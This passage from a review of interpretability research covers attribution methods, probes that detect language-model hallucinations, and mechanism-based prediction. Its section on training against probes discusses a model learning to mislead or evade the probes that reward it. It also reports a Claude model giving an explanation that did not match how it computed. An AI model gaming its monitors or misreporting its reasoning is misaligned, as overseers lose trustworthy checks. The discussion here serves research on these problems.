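Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method counted a past bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The researchers measured disagreement in several ways, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and found that it was frequent across data types and models. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of their answers either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

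*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. Users then have fewer conflicting explanations to resolve, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Even a single method can rank features differently after a developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly related, no method can simultaneously rank them all, match each model faithfully and keep the same ranking after retraining. If two features carry the same information, some equally good models will rely more on the first and others on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between models. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which cuts ranking flips to below 1% but reports interchangeable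 features as tied. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the one model that a hospital uses and may want to understand.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how a model would respond to a change in a feature. For example, would a patient's predicted risk rise or fall if her temperature were slightly higher? Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

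1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
2. The feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
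3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the patient with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually qualify.

Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between two possible behaviours from the attribution alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where each term is the rule's chance of being right about one of the two behaviours, for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for both.

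To see why, suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from her temperature alone. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal her predicted risk minus the average prediction over the baseline. If both are 0.3, the attribution is 0, whether the predicted risk near her temperature is rising, falling or flat. In each case, the model's predictions at other temperatures can make the average 0.3.

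The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where these methods work, or to the plain gradient, which correctly describes very small changes. It also concerns the worst case, which ordinary training might not produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against what happened when they varied a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

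The paper suggests instead changing the feature many times and running the model each time. By its calculation, about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect of ten watermark pixels on an output over 90% of the time, without false alarms. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change with the pixels.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion about tabular data by a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs, beyond what the prediction itself reveals. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative if the model's complexity is limited, for example by a maximum tree depth. A developer who can prove that a model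 is this simple can add that fact to the explanation, but large neural networks are popular partly because of their complexity.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

Even an imperfect explanation would be useful if it helped people notice errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system. Written explanations made them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Their decisions improved overall because the advice was right 75% of the time.

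Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Seeing the two assessments disagree didn't change people's decisions.

Other recent experiments had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had first chosen correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer about a third of the time, and people who had first chosen wrongly rejected its correct answer about half the time.

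Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argues in a post on a Columbia University statistics blog that accepting a wrong output should not always count as overreliance. For example, someone who knows little about cars does best by always following advice that is right 75% of the time, even though they will accept every error. An explanation helps such a person only if it makes wrong advice look different from right advice.

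Explanations may help people catch wrong outputs when they make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if checking became easier or more worthwhile than trusting. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right from wrong. It also reports that explanations can help when they point out informative discrepancies. For example, if a chatbot quotes a sentence from a contract, a user can look it up, but a doctor shown a heat map on the right lung has to make the diagnosis again.

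Language models can also give written explanations of their answers, but these may not describe what produced the answer. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a Claude model said it had carried the 1 when it had added two numbers another way. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can be more revealing. For example, a detail in GPT-5.2's reasoning pointed to a leaked test problem. But Gani and colleagues found in 2026 that confident-sounding reasoning can accompany poor accuracy. A detail in the reasoning can therefore expose a fault, but the absence of such a detail doesn't show that the stated steps produced the answer.

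### Testing what an explanation suggests

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that post-hoc explanations are only approximate, but argues that they can still produce hypotheses for researchers to test. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), an explanation suggested that grass and human heads affected a network's choice between two similar dog breeds, Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute, so the researchers pasted a person into 60 photographs. The average score for "Siberian husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, compared with 0.342 when they pasted in a blank patch. This experiment shows that the person affected the output, which the explanation had only suggested.

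An intervention can miss a shortcut if it changes one part of an image while other parts carry the same information. Suppose a heat map of the pneumonia model highlights the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, but covering the token leaves the outputs unchanged. The model might still be using the shortcut, because many other regions also identified the hospital in the images that Zech and colleagues studied. Testing on patients from Indiana showed the fall in performance without anyone knowing which pixels were responsible.

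If an explanation shows nothing suspicious, the hospital has learned little. Suppose that half of all models like the hospital's rely on a shortcut, and that reviewers with heat maps notice it in 30% of those models and wrongly suspect a shortcut in 10% of the others. If the reviewers suspect a shortcut, the chance that the model relies on one rises from 50% to 75%, which is a good reason to run a test. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 44%.

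## Reading likely errors from a model's activations

A person reading a heat map still has to judge whether the output deserves trust. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate the probability that an output is wrong from the model's activations. They can check these probabilities against labelled cases, but the probe gives no explanation for them.

Most recent work of this kind concerns language models. To build a simple linear probe for factual questions, a researcher would do the following:

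1. Put several hundred questions with known answers to the model and keep its answers.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Record the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. This gives a list h of several thousand numbers for each answer.
4. Find a list of weights w and a constant b so that p = σ(w·h + b) is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability.
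5. Calculate p for answers that played no part in the fitting, and compare it with their labels.

If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and −0.4 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 1.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 1, and the probability of an error would be 0.73.

The language model's weights stay fixed, so the probe doesn't change the model's answers, and it adds almost no computation. Semantic entropy may need ten more answers to each question. A probe can also run before the model has written its answer, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes these early probes from those that run afterwards. An early probe can only predict how the model is likely to do on the question, since there is no answer yet to assess.

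A probe can also be a small neural network, but this may not help much. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares the two types on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report a larger advantage for the neural network, with an AUROC of 0.953 against 0.902 on one dataset. But their accuracy figures are the same as these AUROCs to four digits, which is very unlikely for two different measures and suggests a mistake.

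### Invented names and dates in long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of names, dates and references, some of them invented. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that score each such entity as the model writes it. The researchers asked several open models for detailed answers about science, law, medicine and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4, with a search engine, then picked out the entities and labelled each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the researchers counted the last two groups as invented.

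The probe scores every token, and each entity gets the highest score among its tokens. This suits phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the final digits may be wrong. The researchers also tried adding adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the language model, so that training could adjust the activations to make errors easier to detect.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, which on long answers compares invented entities with real ones.

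| | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The researchers did not train the probes on the medical answers or the mathematics problems. The trivia test was easier than it might seem, because they kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

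Asking two Llama models whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The activations therefore contained information about errors that the models' replies did not convey.

Adapters can make the model they monitor less accurate. When nothing limited how far the adapters changed the model's behaviour, the accuracy of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on a general knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities restored accuracy to 71.2% and lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.004.

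All these figures for long answers depend on Claude's labels. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 entities were invented, the procedure would flag 161 of them and 126 real ones, so 44% of its flags would be wrong.

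Random labelling errors would make a good probe look worse than it is, but systematic errors could make it look better. For example, the name of a real but obscure chemist may be hard to find online and rare in the model's training text. Claude would then label the name as impossible to verify, the probe might flag it as unfamiliar, and this would count as a success. When the researchers relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, AUROC rose by only about 0.01, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

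Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make Llama-3.3-70B abstain on SimpleQA's short factual questions, stopping its answer whenever the probe's score for a token passed 0.5. The share of questions it answered fell from 76% to 19%, and its accuracy on those rose from 28% to 50%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9%, and right answers from 21% to 10%. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, the model's score per 100 questions would rise from −34 to about 0, the same as if it declined every question. The researchers conclude that the method is impractical for now because it loses so many right answers.

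### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Probes trained on short answers don't transfer well to long ones. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on long answers, the AUROC of probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of trivia examples. Training on long answers and testing on trivia reduced AUROC by less than 0.05.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, looked for the causes of such losses by varying one part of the method at a time. They compared 19 kinds of probe input, called features, on seven datasets: three of short factual questions, two of yes/no questions and two of multiple-choice questions. The simplest features are the raw activations. Others summarise the model's token probabilities or its attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The internal variance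 feature has only three numbers. Two measure how much the activations vary from layer to layer, and the third measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

The first two columns of results show averages across five models, with each probe trained and tested on the same dataset. The last two show AUROC for one model, Qwen3-8B, on datasets the probe was not trained on.

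| Feature | AUROC, same dataset | ECE, same dataset | AUROC, new dataset, same question type | AUROC, new question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activations of the last token | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the question compared with the answer | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

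Raw activations did best on familiar data, but on a new type of question they lost most of their advantage over guessing, while the performance of internal variance hardly changed. Srey and colleagues suggest that the raw features carry biases specific to a task. This is plausible because each probe had roughly 800 training answers but needed thousands of weights for raw activations, so it could use almost anything that happened to correlate with right answers. If a model is good at geography and bad at pop songs, for instance, activity that represents geography will predict right answers to held-out questions from the same quiz, but it may be useless for yes/no questions about logic. Internal variance gives the probe only three numbers, which leave much less room for information about the topic.

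However, some single-number features gave unstable results, and probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in roughly opposite orders. When the researchers repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 3 12B, raw activations again lost much of their lead on new types of question, but the ranking of the features changed substantially. More complex probes generally did worse on unfamiliar datasets.

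With a good feature, 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to get most of the benefit. Label quality also mattered. On one set of science questions, labels based on how many words an answer shared with the answer key matched a person's labels only 55% of the time, while a language model's labels matched 94% of the time. Probes trained on the language model's labels had the highest AUROC. When the researchers asked the model for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, probes usually did worse, even though the answers were just as accurate.

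The hardest test used claims from longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. A probe trained on the last-token activations for 256 claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set of biographies, but averaged 0.62 over eight other sets. The spread of the model's token probabilities, which needs no training, averaged 0.68. Probes trained on all seven question datasets were roughly as good as such training-free methods, and no approach was consistently best.

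### Training a model against its probes

Because a probe takes little compute to run, developers can use it to reward a model during training as well as to check finished answers. But the model may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B with rewards from a probe.

One probe finds each checkable claim in a long answer, and another estimates the probability that it is false. If the probability is high, the model gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise these scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for all four probes, using web search to check the claims. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, compared with an estimated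 $344,000 with Gemini.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The researchers attribute 35 of those points to the model making fewer false claims after a retraction or correction was inserted into its answer, 13 to the claims it fixed or retracted, and only 10 to the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. The original model, without this training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 30% when given the same error detection and insertions.

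During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while that copy processed the new model's text. The new model therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations, but it could still have learned to write text that misled the probes.

To test whether the signal had survived training, the researchers used the reward probes to pick the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model. The success rates, as judged by Gemini, were almost the same. The trained model also made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors by making fewer claims.

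The error-detecting probes also still worked on the trained model, and training had not rewarded the model for changing their scores. At the chosen threshold, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, but they caught only 56% of all false claims. Of those they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

This evidence comes from one model and 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that more training would lead the model to evade the probes. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final scores. The researchers checked samples by hand, but text that led Gemini to make the same error in both labelling and scoring would still count as an improvement.

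### Falsehood or unfamiliarity

A probe that predicts errors well might be detecting that the model has little information about the subject, which often leads to a wrong answer, rather than detecting falsehood itself.

Models do represent something like this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active components, called features. (Srey and colleagues use "feature" for any input to a probe.) Some features were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to the real film "12 Angry Men"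 and another to the invented "20 Angry Men".

The researchers also changed the strength of these features. When they strengthened the unknown-subject feature in the smaller model, it refused nearly every question in their test and declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-subject feature, the model invented an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The features therefore affect whether the model answers, much like the circuit that Anthropic traced in Claude. But they become active as the model reads the name, before it has written an answer, so they can't indicate whether that answer is true.

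*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model gives a false answer about a familiar subject. For instance, a model may link Barack Obama strongly with Chicago, which helps when the question is where he studied but leads to an error when it is where he was born.

The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts to complete and got 8,787 wrong answers. To find out which errors relied on learned associations with the subject, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They counted an error as relying on an association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which was true of 1,406 errors, or 16%. The table shows how well different methods separated each type of error from correct answers.

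| What the method uses | AUROC, errors without an association | AUROC, errors from an association |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone predicted the first type of error with an AUROC of 0.87, without any information from inside the model. A probe can therefore score high largely by separating famous subjects from obscure ones. For errors that rest on an association, page views and answer probabilities were no better than guessing, and the best probe was only moderately better.

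The comparison is partly circular, since the researchers chose these errors because the model used the subject's name much as it did when answering correctly. But changing other activations gave similar results, which the sorting didn't guarantee. The 0.69 is also compatible with the activations containing some information about truth beyond familiarity.

Errors from an association made up about 1% of wrong answers on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular, where users may least expect them. An overall AUROC can hide this weakness, much as the overall figure for the pneumothorax model hid its poor results on patients without a chest drain.

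Models can also make mistakes when they have the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between two scientists and separately answered questions about the facts that should have settled the choice. When one Claude model chose wrongly, it answered both factual questions correctly 61% of the time. A probe that detected only missing knowledge would be unlikely to catch these errors.

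Other results suggest that probes detect more than unfamiliar names. Obeso and colleagues' probes did well on mathematics problems, which contain few names. The probes may have succeeded partly by detecting which problems were hard. Detecting difficulty also helped the methods in the *Jeopardy!* study described earlier.

The same probes also worked on text that other models had written, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from their own model. Here the activations come from the model reading the text, so they can't show how the other model produced it. Probes generally did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may state true facts that the smaller model reading them lacks, which the probe would then wrongly flag as made up.

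### Testing the probe itself

A probe is a prediction model with its own error rate, so it needs the same tests as the model it monitors, and those tests still require labels. For example, a developer who tries a probe on each of a language model's dozens of layers and keeps the best one needs a fresh set of labelled answers to measure how good that probe is.

Combining different kinds of data can also inflate a probe's test score, as it did for the pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues studied. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests probes that check answers against a source document. Their AUROC was 0.894 when the test pooled several tasks and models with different error rates, but averaged 0.859 within each task. Ranking answers by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but length explained little of the probes' success, because their AUROC was still 0.881 among answers of similar length.

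A probe's probabilities also need a calibration check. In Srey and colleagues' study, the features that best separated correct from incorrect answers had an ECE above 0.2, even on the dataset used for training. With about 200 test answers per dataset and ten bins, chance alone would produce an average ECE of at most about 0.09. Calibration is likely to get worse when error rates change. In the same study, 33% of Qwen3-8B's claims in one set of biographies were correct and 89% of its claims about books were, although stricter checking of the biographies may explain part of the difference. A probe calibrated for the biographies would probably give far too many warnings about the books.

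Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, and a probe to flag drug names that the chatbot may have invented. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real names, the probe catches 72% of invented ones. Obeso and colleagues' best probe had the same rates on long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The table applies these rates to 1,000 drug names, assuming the hospital later switches to a more accurate chatbot and the probe works equally well on it.

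| Invented names | Invented names flagged | Real names flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged names that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 80 | 64% | 7% |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 13% | 0.7% |

With the better chatbot, seven out of eight flags would be false alarms, even though the probe is no worse. *Grounding Probes* reports a real example. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, was 0.76 overall but only 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers.

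The hospital would also have to check that the probe works equally well. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model at one layer, so a hospital that changed chatbots would need either to train a new probe or to run the new chatbot's answers through the old chatbot and use the existing probe there. Prasad and colleagues' probes kept working after the model had a short period of further training, but switching to a different model is a much bigger change.

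With the first chatbot, a doctor can expect about 7% of unflagged drug names to be invented. Looking a name up in a drug reference would settle whether the drug exists, with or without the probe.

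## Predicting behaviour outside the test data from a model's mechanism

A probe learns from labelled answers which activations tend to accompany errors, and it often does worse on kinds of question that those answers didn't include. Some researchers hope that interpretability can also reveal the rule a model follows, so that they could work out how it would treat untested inputs. An engineer who reads a calculator's program and finds the schoolbook method of addition doesn't need to try every pair of numbers. Knowing the rule would also help researchers distinguish models that score equally well on a held-out test but have learned different things, a problem D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. Most post hoc explanations can't reveal the rule because they describe a single prediction.

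### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this hope on models small enough to train by the hundred. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- **Counting:** a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
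- **Nesting:** the numbers must match, and at no point, reading from the left, may the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones.

The rules disagree about the string "())(()".

| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The running total ends at 0, so the string is true under the counting rule. But the total drops to −1 at the third bracket, which closes a bracket that was never opened, so the string is false under the nesting rule.

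Half the training strings had correctly nested brackets and half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could label them all correctly by either counting or checking the nesting. On held-out strings of the same kind, every model was right at least 99% of the time. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, which a counting model would label true and a nesting model false. Of the 270 models, 66 labelled every new string true. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, but only three of these labelled them all false. A further 18 labelled the new strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have been using that rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Most of the other models were somewhere in between.

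Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every earlier token. To predict a model's rule from these weights, Li and colleagues measured them at the end of ordinary strings, where the model produces its label. In some models, a head gave all the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones more attention than any other position, or gave them all less. The researchers counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

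Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings false, as nesting requires. Only 68% of the models that labelled most new strings false had such a head, so checking for one would miss the rest. A model could also label most of the new strings correctly and still be wrong on four in ten.

The researchers also tested whether they could predict the rule for models they had not used to find the pattern. They compared predictions based on hierarchical heads with predictions based on either a few general attention statistics or the training settings alone (the number of layers and heads, and the strength of a penalty on large weights). The table gives the AUROC for separating nesting models from the rest.

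| What the prediction uses | Training settings seen before | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a developer had already tested models with the same settings, those settings were the best predictor of a model's behaviour outside the test data, so there was little need to examine the model's internals. When the combination of settings was new, predictions based on the settings were barely better than guessing, but attention patterns still helped predict the behaviour.

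### A sign that can work against its own rule

A hierarchical head looks like the part of the model that applies the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly, and measured how the model then handled the new strings.

Some heads gave more attention to the offending positions on these strings. When the researchers disabled attention in models with such heads, the models followed nesting less closely, as expected if the heads help apply the rule. Other heads gave more attention to the remaining positions. Their presence predicted nesting about as well, but disabling attention in models with these heads made the models follow nesting more closely, so the heads had been interfering with the rule. Disabling heads one at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

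The reversal appears only when heads are sorted by their behaviour on the new strings, where a quarter of the most common type changed what they did. When heads were sorted by their behaviour on ordinary strings, both main types seemed to support nesting. Disabling attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of that effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A developer who disables a component and sees no harm on the usual test could therefore wrongly conclude that the component doesn't matter for inputs that the test left out.

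A sign with no known causal role is still useful. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, but sailors do better if they trust it. Similarly, a developer choosing between two bracket models could pick the one with a hierarchical head, or test the other more thoroughly. But the sign doesn't show how to repair a model, and strengthening these heads might make it nest less reliably. The sign may also stop predicting whether models follow the rule, without warning, if developers change how they train them, since nobody knows why the two are linked.

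Li and colleagues' second experiment shows how much internal signs of a model's behaviour can vary in strength. They studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that uses the sentence's structure moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Again, both rules fit the training data. Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, 76% favoured the structural rule on new sentences. Their figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so finding the head made the structural rule only modestly more likely, and disabling the head changed almost nothing.

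These percentages are frequencies over a population of models, so applying them to one large model raises the reference class problem again, with models in place of patients. Li and colleagues could find out which patterns went with nesting because they had hundreds of models, knew the candidate rules and had strings that distinguished those rules. The developer of a large language model usually has one finished model, which may follow many partial rules that nobody has listed. Single heads also tend to matter less in larger models. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more study of how models develop during training, adds that researchers who find a mechanism in one model usually don't know whether it exists in a larger version or in a copy trained with another random seed. It cites work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), which found that the broad mechanisms were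 consistent across model sizes and stages of training. This is encouraging, but a prediction about unusual inputs may depend on the details that vary.

### Checking whether a model used its usual method

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, come closer to assessing whether a single output is correct. They used only internal features that experiments had shown to affect the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to predict whether it had answered a given question correctly.

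One of their five tasks is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna". Earlier research had found that language models do this by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name, and then producing the name in that position. To check whether the model has done so for a new sentence, the method works roughly like this:

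1. Run the model on the new sentence and copy the part of its activations that represents the position, here "first".
2. Run it on a sentence that it is known to complete correctly, such as "Carl and Dora went to the shop, and Carl gave a drink to", where the answer is the second name.
3. Replace the position activations with the copied ones. If they represent "first" in the usual way, the output changes from "Dora" to "Carl".
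4. Repeat this with other known sentences. The share of outputs that change as predicted is the score for the new answer.

A high score suggests that the model handled the new sentence by the method that works on familiar ones. Huang and colleagues call this scoring method counterfactual simulation. They compared it with confidence scores based on token probabilities and with probes trained to detect wrong answers. They created shifts by altering details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency in a question about whether a price lies in a given range. The table gives AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on six of their ten shifts, with the best version of the confidence score and of the simulation in each case.

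| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in a range, new currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing with a name, new language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new language | 90%, 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
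| Multiple choice, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUROC was 13.8% higher than that of earlier methods. Without a shift, it had no consistent advantage. On the price questions, for example, the probe scored 0.96 on ordinary data and the simulation scored 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe lost most of its advantage over guessing. Srey and colleagues found the same weakness in probes trained on raw activations.

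The advantage is larger for tasks that researchers understand better. It was largest for names and prices, where they know the steps, and small for multiple choice, where the questions range from algebra to law and share little except their format. The scores also depend on details of the method. For prices, the method scored 0.86 with a hand-written rule for reading the answer out of the model's text, and 0.62 without it.

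The method also seems bound to miss false facts that the model has learned as firmly as true ones. It takes the model's new answer and checks whether the activations produce the same answer elsewhere, so it measures consistency, and a firmly learned false fact should pass. The high scores for recalling facts suggest that few of the errors in that test were of this kind, but the earlier results on errors that rest on learned associations suggest that such errors are common for famous subjects.

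Huang and colleagues found that features with a tested causal role predicted best, while Li and colleagues found that a pattern with the wrong causal role predicted well. These results are compatible because the prediction tasks differed. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole model follows by comparing it with many other models. Huang and colleagues had one model and needed to know whether it was still using a particular method on a particular input, and a feature the method doesn't use is of little help for that. *Inside-Out* extends the approach to image models, using their internal circuits to choose between models and to monitor them when no labels are available.

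### Proving a level of accuracy

Both studies produce scores that someone has to check against labelled cases, and a proof would be stronger. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, running the model on all of them proves how accurate it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding the model's mechanism makes a shorter proof possible.

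The task was to find the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K was four and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences. The researchers trained 151 copies of a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which were right on 99.9% of sequences on average.

The model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 12 times as much as 48. The hardest cases are those like 50, 49, 49, 49, where the three smaller numbers together get nearly as much attention as the largest.

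This knowledge reduces the number of cases that a proof has to check. The model's preference for each possible output is partly a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. If the model correctly outputs 50 when the other places all contain 12, and when they all contain 30, it will also be correct when they contain a mixture of 12s and 30s. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which has a special role because the model produces its answer there) and one other. An even shorter proof uses the model's low attention to numbers well below the largest. It treats those numbers as a group and assumes the worst about which of them is present.

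The table shows how much accuracy some of these proofs guarantee. A proof's length is the number of operations needed to carry it out.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

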